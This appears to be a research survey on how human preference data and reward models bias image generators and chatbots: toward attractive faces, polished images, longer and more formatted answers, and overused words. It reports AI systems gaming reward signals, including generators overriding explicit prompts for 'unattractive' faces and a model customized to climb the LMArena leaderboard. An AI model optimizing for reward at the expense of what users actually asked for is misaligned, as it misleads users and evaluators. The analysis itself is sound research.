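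The two real photographs in each set make the most useful comparison, since neither has the flaws of a generated image. Participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, under both the fidelity instruction (p = 0.0018) and the aesthetic one (p = 0.0006), and the effect was larger under the aesthetic instruction (p = 0.028). There was weaker evidence that more trustworthy faces also tended to rank higher. More familiar faces did not. If people had liked faces mainly because they were easy to process, familiar faces should have ranked higher too, although a study of 47 people could miss a small effect.

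Participants rated attractiveness after ranking the same faces, so ranking a face highly may have led them to rate it as more attractive. Ratings from a separate group would remove this problem.

Mannering and colleagues then used the participants' choices to simulate a leaderboard. On public leaderboards such as LMArena, users pick the better of two images from different generators, and the site turns the picks into chess-style Elo ratings. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry rewards on another scale, where a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of being picked.

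One simulation compared less attractive real faces (average rating 34.1) with more attractive AI faces (67.9). The AI faces scored about 124 points higher, which corresponds to a win rate of 67% and a reward gap of 0.71. In the reverse simulation, the real faces were more attractive (63.5 against 53.7) but scored only 12 points higher.

The effect looks much weaker in the reverse simulation, but the gap in attractiveness was also much smaller. A straight line through the two results gives about 3 Elo points for each point of attractiveness, and an AI lead of about 19 Elo points when the faces are equally attractive. Two results are weak evidence for a linear relationship, and Mannering and colleagues present the simulations as demonstrating a weakness; they don't claim to measure the distortion in any real leaderboard.

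### Editing one attribute at a time

To test the reward models, the researchers changed faces one attribute at a time, much as Tinbergen did with his model fish. CelebA-HQ labels each photograph for 40 attributes, including "attractive", "young" and "wearing lipstick". The researchers took 100 photographs and used an image-editing model to shift each attribute by four random amounts, from −0.5 to 0.5, which produced 16,000 edited faces. They calculated how closely each reward model's scores followed the strength of each edit.

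| Scoring model | Trained on people's choices between images | Attribute with the strongest correlation | Correlation for "attractive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | Attractive | 0.68 |
| PickScore | Yes | Attractive | 0.64 |
| HPSv3 | Yes | Attractive | 0.52 |
| MPS | Yes | Attractive, level with pointy nose | 0.49 |
| ImageReward | Yes | Narrow eyes (−0.39) | 0.30 |
| LAION-Aesthetics | No | Blond hair (0.37) | Not in its top five |
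| CLIP | No | Heavy makeup (−0.33) | Not in its top five |

Developers built several of the reward models on CLIP, which measures how well a picture matches a caption. CLIP doesn't favour attractive faces in this test, so the reward models probably acquired the tendency from the preference data. The LAION-Aesthetics predictor is a less neutral control because it scored images of women higher than images of men in a 2026 audit by Taylor and colleagues.

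ImageReward is the exception among the preference models. Its raters had different instructions, which emphasized fidelity, harmlessness and the match to the text over personal taste. This fits the smaller effect that Mannering and colleagues found under their fidelity instruction, although the reward models differ in other ways too. More detailed captions reduced the correlation for most models and eliminated it for ImageReward.

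An edit towards "attractive" can also change a face's apparent age or the sharpness of the picture. The next attributes for PickScore were "young" (0.56) and "oval face" (0.55), which suggests that the labels overlap.

The researchers tested HPSv3 on unedited photographs, which avoid problems with editing. HPSv3 is the only one of the five preference models whose training data included real photographs. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with the attractiveness labels in CelebA-HQ, and also with beauty ratings in a separate set of faces. This accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores. Some of the correlation may come from the photography, since good lighting can make both the picture and the face look better.

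### Average faces and exaggerated faces

Faces are useful for separating typicality from exaggeration because psychologists already have a theory of the average face. Face-space theory represents each face as a point in a many-dimensional space, with the average face at the centre. Faces near the centre tend to look familiar and attractive but are harder to remember.

*AI Hyperrealism* (Miller, Steward and colleagues, 2023) compared 100 real White faces with 100 from StyleGAN2, an older generator that learned to imitate photographs. The 124 participants judged the AI faces to be human 65.9% of the time and the real ones 51.1%. Another 610 people, who didn't know that some of the faces were AI-generated, scored them on 14 attributes. They rated the AI faces as more average, familiar and attractive than the real ones, and less memorable.

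When participants judged whether a face was human, they were misled mainly by well-proportioned features, familiarity and being easy to forget. These qualities often go with averageness, but participants made little use of averageness itself. Attractive faces were less likely to pass as human when the other attributes were equal.

The effect also depended on race. Miller and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that participants judged White AI faces to be human more often than real White faces (69.5% against 52.2%), but this was not true of non-White faces (50.5% against 51.3%). About 69% of StyleGAN2's training faces were White, which may have made the White faces it generated closer to average.

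StyleGAN2 had no reward model, so a generator can produce unusually average and attractive faces just by imitating photographs. An attractive AI face alone is therefore not evidence that preference training exaggerated anything.

The attribute edits add some evidence about what the reward models favour. The correlations of 0.49 to 0.68 show that scores mostly kept rising as faces were pushed in the same direction, as they would with the reward 0.5x. If scores instead peaked at the average face, as with the reward −0.1x² from the earlier example, and the original faces lay evenly on both sides of that average, the same push would raise some scores and lower others, leaving a correlation near zero.

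But the attractive direction may lead towards the average. If most of the original faces start at x = −2, moving them towards 0 raises the score even if the average face scores highest. The edits stopped at 0.5, and a single correlation doesn't show whether the scores would have fallen beyond that. The results therefore support a preference for one direction but don't show a preference for faces outside the human range. Stronger edits could show whether the scores eventually fall, as the gull chicks' pecking did when the rods became too thick.

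### What optimization did to the faces

Mannering and colleagues next trained two generators to produce higher-scoring images, using HPSv2.1 as the reward model for Stable Diffusion v1.5 and PickScore for a smaller face generator. A separate model, which agreed with human labels on 81% of test photographs, estimated the attractiveness of the results from 0 to 1. Estimated attractiveness rose over three rounds of training in both cases, and the faces became younger and more often female. In the PickScore run, non-White faces often became White.

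The clearest case of a reward model steering images away from the user's request came from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face". The researchers used ReNO, which raises the reward by adjusting the random noise a generator starts from, without changing the generator itself. With HPSv2.1 as the reward and PixArt-α as the generator, 20 steps raised the average attractiveness of the faces from 0.15 to 0.87. The HPSv2.1 score rose from 0.284 to 0.348, although the pictures no longer matched the prompt. With another generator, SDXL-Turbo, attractiveness rose from 0.49 to 0.69.

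A longer run on 300 images also changed the faces' apparent gender and age. According to an automatic classifier, 61 went from male to female and three from female to male. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger, and many moved into the 16 to 24 group.

Training on these reward models narrowed the spread of faces, as a preference for average faces would, and shifted the whole distribution, as exaggeration would. The narrowing is hard to interpret because the attractiveness estimate can't go above 1, so scores near the top bunch together. This limit also hides any movement beyond the range of real faces. The shift towards 16- to 24-year-olds is evidence against a pure preference for the average, since most adults are older than that.

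Nobody showed the optimized faces to raters, so it is unclear whether people who saw the prompt would reject an attractive face, as in ordinary overoptimization, or still pick it, as they would a supernormal stimulus.

### Removing attractiveness from the score

Mannering and colleagues also tried to correct the reward models' scores after training. With S for the original score and A for estimated attractiveness, they used

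adjusted score = S + b₀A + b₁.

They chose the two constants to keep the adjusted score close to the original while reducing its mutual information with A. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and it is zero when the two are independent.

They tested the correction on 50,000 faces from five generators. Before the correction, the correlations between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35. These were much lower than in the editing experiment because the pictures also differed in many other ways. After the correction, they ranged from −0.01 to 0.11. For HPSv3 and Stable Diffusion v3.5, the correlation fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

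The correction changes the scores very little. A linear adjustment that completely removes a correlation of r removes r² of the variance in the scores, or about 11% when r is 0.33.

Subtracting attractiveness from the scores may also remove useful information. A face with misshapen eyes is both less attractive and a worse picture, so the subtraction weakens the penalty for the fault. The researchers didn't train a generator on the adjusted scores. Such a generator might learn to make faces that people find attractive but that get low attractiveness scores from the estimator. Mannering and colleagues consider the effect of the rating instructions the more lasting result, because better instructions could reduce the bias in the preference data itself.

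### Prompts that ask for ugly pictures

Attractiveness is one case of a wider conflict between what most people like and what a particular user wants. An artist may want clashing colours, blur or a frightened face. In *Position*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested whether reward models recognize a good answer to such a request.

The researchers started with 300 ordinary image captions and had a language model rewrite each one to ask for two to four qualities that usually count as bad under rating guidelines, such as poor lighting. Image generators then made one picture from the ordinary prompt and one from the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model, whose judgements agreed well with people's, decided which picture fitted the rewritten prompt better. The reward models were given the same task.

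| Scoring model | Chose the picture that fitted the unusual prompt |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS (first version) | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

The published scores imply that the ugly picture was the right answer in at least nine pairs out of ten, so a model that always picked it would do about as well as CLIP. The low scores are more informative than the high ones, because a model can only get them by repeatedly choosing the prettier picture. HPSv3 chose the prettier picture in most pairs, although it predicts ordinary preferences better than the two earlier versions. PickScore did much better, so reward models don't all have this problem to the same degree.

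Guo and colleagues ran a more controlled test using emotions. They generated pictures of happy people and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad, trying to keep everything else the same. When the prompt specified anger, HPSv3 scored the angry picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time. The figure was 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP, which had no preference training, scored the matching picture higher 96%, 79% and 95% of the time, respectively.

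DanceFlux, a version of the Flux image generator trained with HPSv2.1 and CLIP as rewards, had similar trouble. When it was asked for a picture with "bad" qualities, about 64% of its attempts matched the request no better than its picture for the ordinary prompt. It could produce happy faces but mostly failed with angry ones. Its angry faces averaged 0.27 out of 1 on BLIP's score for anger, compared with 0.51 for the ordinary Flux model.

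### The Scream and other real art

The reward model HPSv3 gives Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, while Guo and colleagues put typical polished AI images at about 10 to 15. About 10,000 real paintings averaged 5.86, below the averages for most image generators on the HPSv3 leaderboard.

These numbers compare scores across different prompts, but HPSv3 learned from pairs of images for the same prompt. Its training therefore didn't determine how a score for a screaming figure should compare with a score for a sunlit kitchen.

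A test with photographs is more convincing because both images in each pair were scored against the same prompt. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with apparently deliberate effects such as blur, grain and odd exposure. For each, they generated a clean picture of the same subject and gave HPSv3 a prompt that specified the photographer's effect. The clean picture scored 5.90 points higher on average, and 13.2 points higher when the photograph imitated or showed worn analogue film. Under the usual Bradley-Terry formula, a gap of 5.90 predicts that raters would choose the clean picture more than 99% of the time.

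The clean pictures were all AI-generated and the blurred or grainy ones were all real photographs, so part of the gap may come from that difference. Pairing each photograph with a sharp photograph of the same scene would show how much comes from the blur or grain.

### How HPSv3's data leaves out disagreement

How HPSv3's developers chose their raters and comparisons helps explain the model's behaviour. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 1.17 million comparisons between images with the same prompt. Some comparisons come from users of the Midjourney image generator, who had picked a favourite among its outputs. For the rest, the developers hired raters and checked the results at several points.

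Twenty professional artists first judged 600 pairs of images, agreeing with one another about 80% of the time. Prospective raters then had to match the artists' choices on at least 16 of 20 pairs from this set. Someone who agrees with the artists on 80% of pairs would pass about 63% of the time. Someone who agrees on 60% would pass about 5% of the time, whether they disagreed out of carelessness or because of consistent but unusual taste.

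Between 9 and 19 raters judged each pair, and only pairs with strong agreement went into training. Ma and colleagues give the threshold as 90% agreement in one place and 95% confidence in another. With nine raters, 90% agreement requires all nine to choose the same image.

This kind of filter can turn a mild majority preference into an almost universal one. Suppose 60% of people prefer a polished picture to a rough one. Nine random raters all choose the polished picture with probability 0.6⁹, or about 1%, and all choose the rough one with probability 0.4⁹, or about 0.03%. Requiring unanimity removes nearly all such pairs from the data, and the polished picture wins about 97% of those that remain.

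Requiring n raters to agree unanimously raises the odds to the nth power, so it multiplies the reward gap by n. Here the gap grows from 0.41 to 3.65. The HPSv3 training loss also uses only the winner of each pair, so the model can't recover the original 60 to 40 split.

The developers also filtered the real photographs used as examples of high quality. They scored photographs from the internet with an automatic aesthetic predictor and kept the top 10% in each category. The dataset's low-quality real images came from an older collection. Excellent photographs that are deliberately rough were probably left out of both groups.

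Guo and colleagues object that this design discards the disagreements in which unconventional taste would appear. They add that 88.95% of the raters were between 18 and 40. The filtering is meant to remove careless clicking, which does cause some disagreement. Agreement with other people can't distinguish careless raters from those with unusual taste, but showing each rater some pairs twice would help, because careless raters would often switch their choice and raters with unusual taste would repeat theirs.

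### The case for a common default taste

An image generator needs defaults for whatever a prompt leaves out. Someone who types "a cat on a sofa" doesn't specify focus or lighting and probably wants a clear, pleasant picture.

There is good evidence that people's tastes in images overlap enough to supply a common standard. HPSv3 correctly predicts 72.8% of the choices in the test data for PickScore, a rival reward model that predicts 70.5% of them. Much of HPSv3's advantage comes from the larger model it builds on, because a version based on CLIP predicts only 63.9%, though that is still well above the 50% expected by chance.

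Guo and colleagues accept that a general preference may be a reasonable default, but they object when it overrides an explicit request. Their results show that a model can make good ordinary pictures and still follow unusual prompts. Google's Nano Banana did both, and the HPSv3 score of its images fell by 9.35 points when it was asked for unattractive pictures, compared with 1.1 points for DanceFlux. In a conference poster, Guo also proposes letting users control how strongly the general preference applies.

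The team behind Flux Krea, an image generator released in 2025, doubts that mixing people's tastes gives a good default. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025), a blog post that quotes the team, describes the usual "AI look" as shiny and bright, with waxy skin and heavily blurred backgrounds. The team partly blames LAION-Aesthetics, which many developers use to select training images and which the team found to be strongly biased towards women, blurry backgrounds, soft textures and bright pictures.

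They also argue that pooling works for matters with a right answer, such as the number of fingers on a hand, but not for style. If one user loves high fashion photography and another loves minimalist drawings, training on both sets of choices may satisfy neither.

A Bradley-Terry calculation supports them. Let x describe a style, and suppose half of the raters like x = 2 best, with reward −0.1(x − 2)², and half like x = −2 best, with reward −0.1(x + 2)². In a comparison between x = 0 and x = 2, the first half choose x = 0 about 40% of the time, and the second half choose it about 77% of the time. The compromise, x = 0, wins 58% of the pooled comparisons, and by symmetry it also beats x = −2. A reward model trained on this data gives the compromise a higher score than either group's favourite style.

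Pooling could therefore make images more alike, but it doesn't obviously make them shiny. Exaggeration explains the shininess better. When Ma and colleagues used PickScore to select and refine images over several rounds, they noticed excessive colour saturation, which is what repeated selection for a liked feature would produce. However, their evidence is a few example pictures, and they were comparing PickScore with their own reward model.

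Flux Krea's developers trained it towards their own taste. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* calls the result an "opinionated" model that avoids the oversaturated AI look. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, it followed prompts for unattractive pictures better than the other Flux models. The choice of raters may not be the reason, because Flux Krea also started from a version of Flux with less earlier training. Krea still uses preference optimization and reinforcement learning in its next series, Krea 2, which is meant to cover many styles.

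### Favourite pictures in the AI Art Turing Test

If reward models reflected only a narrow group of raters, AI pictures might do badly with a larger public. The best test of this comes from the blog Astral Codex Ten, which in 2024 asked readers which of 50 pictures were human-made and which was their favourite. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 11,123 people. The median participant classified 60% of the pictures correctly.

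AI pictures made up 55.6% of the favourites and 52.2% of the other pictures that the same people judged. An average AI picture was therefore about 15% more likely than an average human one to be somebody's favourite, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.14. GPT-4o's stories had an advantage about five times as large.

Even the small advantage depends on which pictures were in the test. According to Astral Codex Ten's *How Did You Do On The AI Art Turing Test?*, AI made the two most popular pictures and six of the top ten, and most of the AI pictures people liked best were Impressionist in style. The set had only one human Impressionist painting, a fairly unpopular Gauguin. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works took the top two places and AI made four of the top ten.

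The organizer also rejected AI pictures with obvious defects and avoided most pictures in the house style of OpenAI's DALL-E. AI art enthusiasts had made the pictures, and many were chosen as especially good examples. The results therefore show that people can like carefully selected AI art that lacks the usual AI look, but not that they like the look itself or would agree with HPSv3.

People who said they loathed AI art chose an AI picture as their favourite 47% of the time, and those with the most positive opinion of it did so 60% of the time. When people in the loathing group chose an AI picture, 80% of them believed a human had made it.

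As with the poems, people tended to credit a human with the work they liked. Participants were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if they later chose it as a favourite, after allowing for each person's general tendency to judge pictures human-made and the picture's general appearance. The link was about as strong for AI pictures as for human ones. Because participants chose favourites after judging all the pictures, believing that a human made a picture may have led them to like it, or the other way round.

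This link complicates the advice to have raters judge fidelity instead of taste. If people think pictures they like look more real, their realism ratings will still partly reflect how much they like them. Mannering's participants ranked attractive faces higher even when asked about fidelity. But Miller found that attractiveness reduced the chance of a face passing as human once other attributes were equal, which is a reason for caution about the link.

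Some viewers look at different things. Professional artists classified 66% of the pictures correctly, and those who also hated AI art got 68% right. One artist told Astral Codex Ten that an AI picture of a ruined gateway, which the organizer especially liked, was full of ornaments that didn't look like anything. Its arches trailed off, and discs that should have matched were different sizes. In her view, human artists who don't know what a detail should be leave it vague.

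Her criticism suggests a specific way a reward model could go wrong. Fine detail in a human picture usually takes skill and time, so raters who glance at two images may reasonably choose the more detailed one. A generator can then raise its score by adding detail that makes no sense. An experiment could test whether artists and ordinary raters who prefer such a picture to a plainer version at first glance still prefer it after looking closely.

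## Length, format and stock phrases in chatbot answers

The chatbot answers that people prefer are often much longer than the human ones. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) randomly sampled 195 exchanges from r/AskDocs, a Reddit forum where verified health professionals volunteer answers to medical questions. They put each question to ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and deleted phrases that would reveal the answer came from a chatbot. Three evaluators from a team of five health professionals then compared each physician's reply with the chatbot's, without being told which was which.

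The evaluators preferred the chatbot's answer in 78.6% of 585 evaluations, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.30. On average, they rated 78.5% of the chatbot's answers as good or very good, compared with 22.1% of the physicians' answers. They rated 45.1% of the chatbot's answers as empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

The physicians' replies averaged 52 words and the chatbot's answers 211. The chatbot's win rate fell to 62.0%, with a gap of 0.49, against the longest quarter of the physicians' replies. The shortest replies in that quarter had about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's answers had at least 168, so the result might have been even closer at equal length. But physicians who write more may also take more care, so length may not explain the whole drop.

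Like the Reddit summaries, the human originals were quick notes, in this case written by volunteers to strangers. The evaluators also coauthored the study and didn't check accuracy separately.

One question came from somebody who had hit their head on a metal bar while running. The physician listed the symptoms that would require a trip to the emergency room. The chatbot gave a similar list, explained concussion and advised rest. The three evaluators rated the physician's reply slightly higher for quality (4.67 against 4.33 out of 5) and the chatbot's much higher for empathy (4.67 against 2.33). All three preferred the chatbot's answer, and a reward model would be trained only on that preference, without the separate ratings.

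A reward model trained on these comparisons could do well by counting words, since the chatbot's answer must have been longer in nearly every pair. The comparisons can't separate the effect of length from that of warmth or medical content, just as the poem comparisons can't separate rhyme from clarity.

### Newer medical comparisons

In a replication, *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, online participants also preferred the chatbot's answers. The researchers coded the content of the answers and found that the chatbot's had more validation, more praise for seeking help, more medical information, a clearer structure and fewer direct instructions. These features tend to appear together, so the replication doesn't separate their effects either.

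Some studies measured accuracy. In *Patient Education in Bariatric Surgery*, chatbots scored higher than a group of experts for accuracy and completeness, and gave fewer misleading or potentially harmful answers. About 76% of the chatbots' answers were rated both comprehensive and accurate, the top mark. Length may still have helped, because a short, correct answer is less likely to count as comprehensive. The researchers also chose general questions they expected chatbots to answer correctly.

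In *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than physicians' Reddit replies in every area except citing sources. The models are much newer, but the human answers are still forum replies.

Evaluators don't always prefer longer answers. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, a study of advice about medicines, physicians did better than ChatGPT with much shorter answers (a median of 77 words against 186). But the evaluators recognized at least 69 of the 70 chatbot answers as AI-written, and some may have marked them down for that reason.

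Researchers can remove most of the difference in length by asking the chatbot for shorter answers. In *Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test*, Nov, Singh and Mann (2023) told ChatGPT to use about as many words as the human provider had. However, they studied whether people could tell the answers apart and whether they trusted them, not which answers they preferred.

### How a slight preference for length grows

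Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the gain from preference training comes from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons, then grouped the answers by length into bands 20 tokens wide. A rise in reward within a band reflects something other than length, and the rest comes from answers moving into longer bands.

| Source of the comparisons | Longer answer won | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after training | Reward gain not due to length |
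|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human raters) | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 and 230 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange (users' votes) | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 and 257 | 53% |
| RLCD (synthetic labels) | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 and 94 | 27% |

WebGPT's raters had the weakest preference for longer answers, yet training on their choices more than doubled answer length. This is possible because preference training can greatly amplify a small difference in reward. A reward model based only on which answer was longer would give that answer 0.23 more reward. With the KL coefficient of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, ideal training would then multiply the odds of the longer answer by about 300.

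The real reward model took the whole answer as input, but it seems to have learned little apart from length. It predicted 61.5% of the choices in the WebGPT test data. When the researchers rebalanced the training data so that longer answers were no longer preferred more often, its accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing.

The same rebalancing worked much better on the Stack Exchange data. The reward model still predicted 61.9% of the choices, and the generator trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens instead of 257. These answers won 57% of comparisons with the normally trained generator's answers.

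Singhal and colleagues also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. Models trained this way beat the starting models 56%, 59% and 64% of the time on the three datasets, compared with 58%, 58% and 63% for those trained with the learned reward models. But the judges were language models simulating human raters, and may have favoured length more than people do.

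These judges responded to more than length. On the WebGPT data, the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer (141 tokens) than those from the generator trained on length (118 tokens). Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the generator had to be more descriptive to reach the target length.

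*Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports a smaller length effect, with raters showing only a modest tendency to choose longer answers. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French government's site for comparing chatbots, warns that users may favour answers that are longer, sound more confident or use more emojis, even when the information is no better.

### Editing answers to isolate each feature

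In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tried to separate length from the features that accompany it. They had a language model rewrite answers to increase one feature while changing as little else as possible. The five features were length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and agreement with the user. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers took the majority judgement. They then compared these judgements with the scores of four reward models, all trained on the same preference data.

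Across the five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, they disagreed more than half the time, which is worse than chance. Agreement was highest for lists, which people favoured about as much as the reward models did. A reward model that favours lists has therefore learned a real human preference, at least for the ordinary questions in this test.

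Some of the disagreement may come from the scoring. People could call a pair a tie, while a reward model almost never gives two answers the same score. The published formula counts anything other than a majority for the edited answer as a vote against it.

The reward model's preference for jargon may have come from its training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. In ordinary answers, technical terms often come with real expertise, so raters may choose such answers for the expertise. When jargon is added without any added knowledge, people tend to dislike the result, but the reward model still rewards it. Training a generator with this reward model could therefore increase its use of jargon, although the researchers didn't test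 this.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which they had added more of the unwanted feature to the rejected answer. The example of vivid stories lacked this kind of comparison. The models' disagreement with people fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 points for jargon, but only 3.4 points for length. For lists it rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, because the retraining penalized something people liked. No rater had judged the extra pairs, and the researchers assumed that the originally chosen answer would still win.

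### Overused words

Readers also recognize chatbot prose by particular words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tested whether preference training could cause this overuse. They had two versions of Llama 3.2, the base model and the finished Instruct model, continue the first halves of 9,853 medical abstracts from 2020.

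The Instruct model used "underscore" as a verb 124.9 times per million words, compared with 4.3 for the base model. The rate for "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and 813 of them were also more common in its text than in the real second halves of the abstracts. So the later training moved the model away from human usage.

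That training included learning from example answers as well as preference training, so Juzek and Ward tested whether people prefer the words themselves. They had the Instruct model write many versions of the same abstracts, then paired versions of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They left out 21 of the best-known "AI words", including "delve", because readers might recognize them. The participants came from countries in the Global South, where technology companies often recruit raters.

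The researchers had 4,039 ratings after excluding nearly half of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks. Participants chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4% of the time. This preference was statistically significant (p < 0.01) in a simple test that treats every rating as independent.

The evidence is weaker after accounting for repeated ratings by the same people and of the same abstracts. Juzek and Ward ran a regression that adjusts for this repetition, but the significance they report is for a difference from 0%, not from 50%, which would be an even split. The regression's figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the 52.4% result is only 1.5 standard errors above an even split. Chance would produce a gap that large about one time in eight.

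Even if the preference is real, it may be too small to explain why the words became more common. A 52.4% win rate gives a reward gap of 0.096. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, ideal training would multiply the odds of the wordier style by about 2.6, but "underscore" became 29 times as common. A much weaker KL penalty or raters with stronger preferences than these participants could explain the difference, but the example answers may also have contributed.

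Participants may dislike overused words once they notice them. They chose the version with more of these words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5% when it didn't. Juzek and Ward noticed this pattern after the experiment and say it needs more data.

The cause of overused sentence patterns is even less certain. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes chatbots' habit of denying one description before offering another mainly to preference training, but acknowledges that this is an inference, since it doesn't compare base models with trained ones.

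### The typicality bias formula

Raters may also favour whatever sounds most familiar, which would affect a generator differently from a taste for jargon. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias and blame it for much of the sameness of chatbot output. They write the reward for an answer y to a prompt x as

r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log π_ref(y|x) + ε(x).

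Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and π_ref is the probability that the starting model gives that answer, which stands in for typicality. The strength of the bias is α, and ε is noise that depends only on the prompt.

Substituting this reward into the earlier rule, which multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β), gives

π_new ∝ π_ref × e^(r_true/β) × e^((α/β) log π_ref) × e^(ε/β).

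The last factor is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it disappears when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. Since e^((α/β) log π_ref) equals π_ref raised to the power α/β, the result is

π_new ∝ π_ref^(1 + α/β) × e^(r_true/β).

Suppose the starting model tells two equally good coffee jokes, A 60% of the time and B 40%. If α is 0.4 and β is 0.1, the exponent is 5. The typicality bias gives A a reward advantage of 0.4 × log 1.5, or 0.16, so raters choose A about 54% of the time. After training, the odds of A are 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the model tells it 88% of the time.

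Joke B would appear as often as the other joke after training if its true reward were about 0.20 higher. Without the typicality bias, an advantage of 0.04 would be enough.

Like the earlier reward −0.1x², this process narrows a distribution without exaggerating any feature. That reward is the typicality formula with α = 0.2, apart from a constant. With an exponent of 5, the standard deviation of a normally distributed feature falls from 1 to 1/√5, or about 0.45.

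Narrowing can still produce text unlike anything people write. If a text has 100 independent features of this kind, the starting model's outputs typically lie about 10 units from the average text, and the trained model's about 4.5. Almost no output of the starting model is that close to average on so many features at once. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) points out that human writing isn't at the most predictable end of a language model's range either.

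Typicality bias is a poor explanation for chatbots' use of "nuanced", a word the base model hardly ever used. The bias has the effect of raising probabilities to a higher power, which mostly makes rare choices rarer, unless the word was already the most likely choice in certain sentences. Something else in the later training probably favoured it.

To estimate α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and helpfulness separately. Among 6,874 pairs of equally correct answers, raters tended to score the more predictable one as more helpful. An answer with a one-standard-deviation advantage in predictability won about 59% of the time. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, depending on the base model used to measure predictability.

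Equally correct answers can still differ in quality. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more predictable and more helpful, in which case α partly measures a preference for clarity.

The estimates also need converting before they go into the formula, because they use the average log probability per token, while the formula uses the log probability of the whole answer. With β at 0.1, an unconverted α of 0.57 would give an exponent of 6.7. For 100-token answers, the converted α is 0.0057, which gives an exponent of about 1.06. The bias still favours the more predictable answer, but it sharpens the distribution far less than one might assume from the published estimates.

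*Is the Judge Its Twin?* cites research that found a major loss of diversity before preference training, when models learn from example answers, so preference training may not be the main source of the narrowing.

Much of the variety in models' answers remains available after training. Zhang and colleagues recovered some of it by asking models for five answers with a probability for each, which made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. For jokes, most of the improvement came from asking for five at once, which raised the diversity score from 30.0 to 58.8. Asking for probabilities as well raised it to 62.5.

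### Style control and Llama 4 Maverick

Length and format also affect public rankings. LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, ranks chatbots from users' votes as it does image generators. In 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang described a correction called style control, which adds differences in length and formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B) + w × (style of A − style of B)).

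The votes determine both the rewards r and the weight w. Suppose one chatbot wins 60% of its comparisons with another, a gap of 0.41, and its longer, more heavily formatted answers account for 0.30 of that. The corrected gap is 0.11, equivalent to a win rate of 53%. The correction can go too far, since an answer may be longer because it contains more useful information.

A dispute over Meta's Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 showed how much a developer could gain by adapting a model to LMArena. Meta's launch announcement advertised the entry's score of 1417, which put it second, behind Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Willison (2025) quotes both companies' statements.

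LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In them, the customized model consistently wrote long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The version Meta released to the public lacked this style, and AiNews reports that it ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

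Meta said it had optimized the experimental version for "conversationality". heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the rules didn't specifically forbid customized entries and that Meta had labelled this one experimental. LMArena changed its policy afterwards.

Emojis and formatting may not explain the entire fall in rank, since the two versions' answers may also have differed in content. A cleaner test would be to rewrite one version's answers in the other's style and have users vote again.

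### Human-like tone

*HumT DumT* (Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky, 2025) found that users preferred less human-sounding responses in five preference datasets, although the popularity of the emoji-filled Maverick might suggest otherwise. The paper's measure, HumT, uses the language model GPT-2 to compare how likely a text is to follow "He said" or "She said" with how likely it is to follow "It said". Warm language and pronouns, especially "I", tend to raise the score.

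In all five datasets, the preferred answers had lower HumT scores on average than the rejected ones, meaning they sounded less human. The gap was largest, at about 4%, in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with people from 75 countries. For greetings, however, users preferred answers that sounded about 3% more human.

Some of the rejected answers sounded human but were also bad, so the tone itself may not be the cause. Some promised to help without answering the question, and in one the chatbot claimed to be 30 years old.

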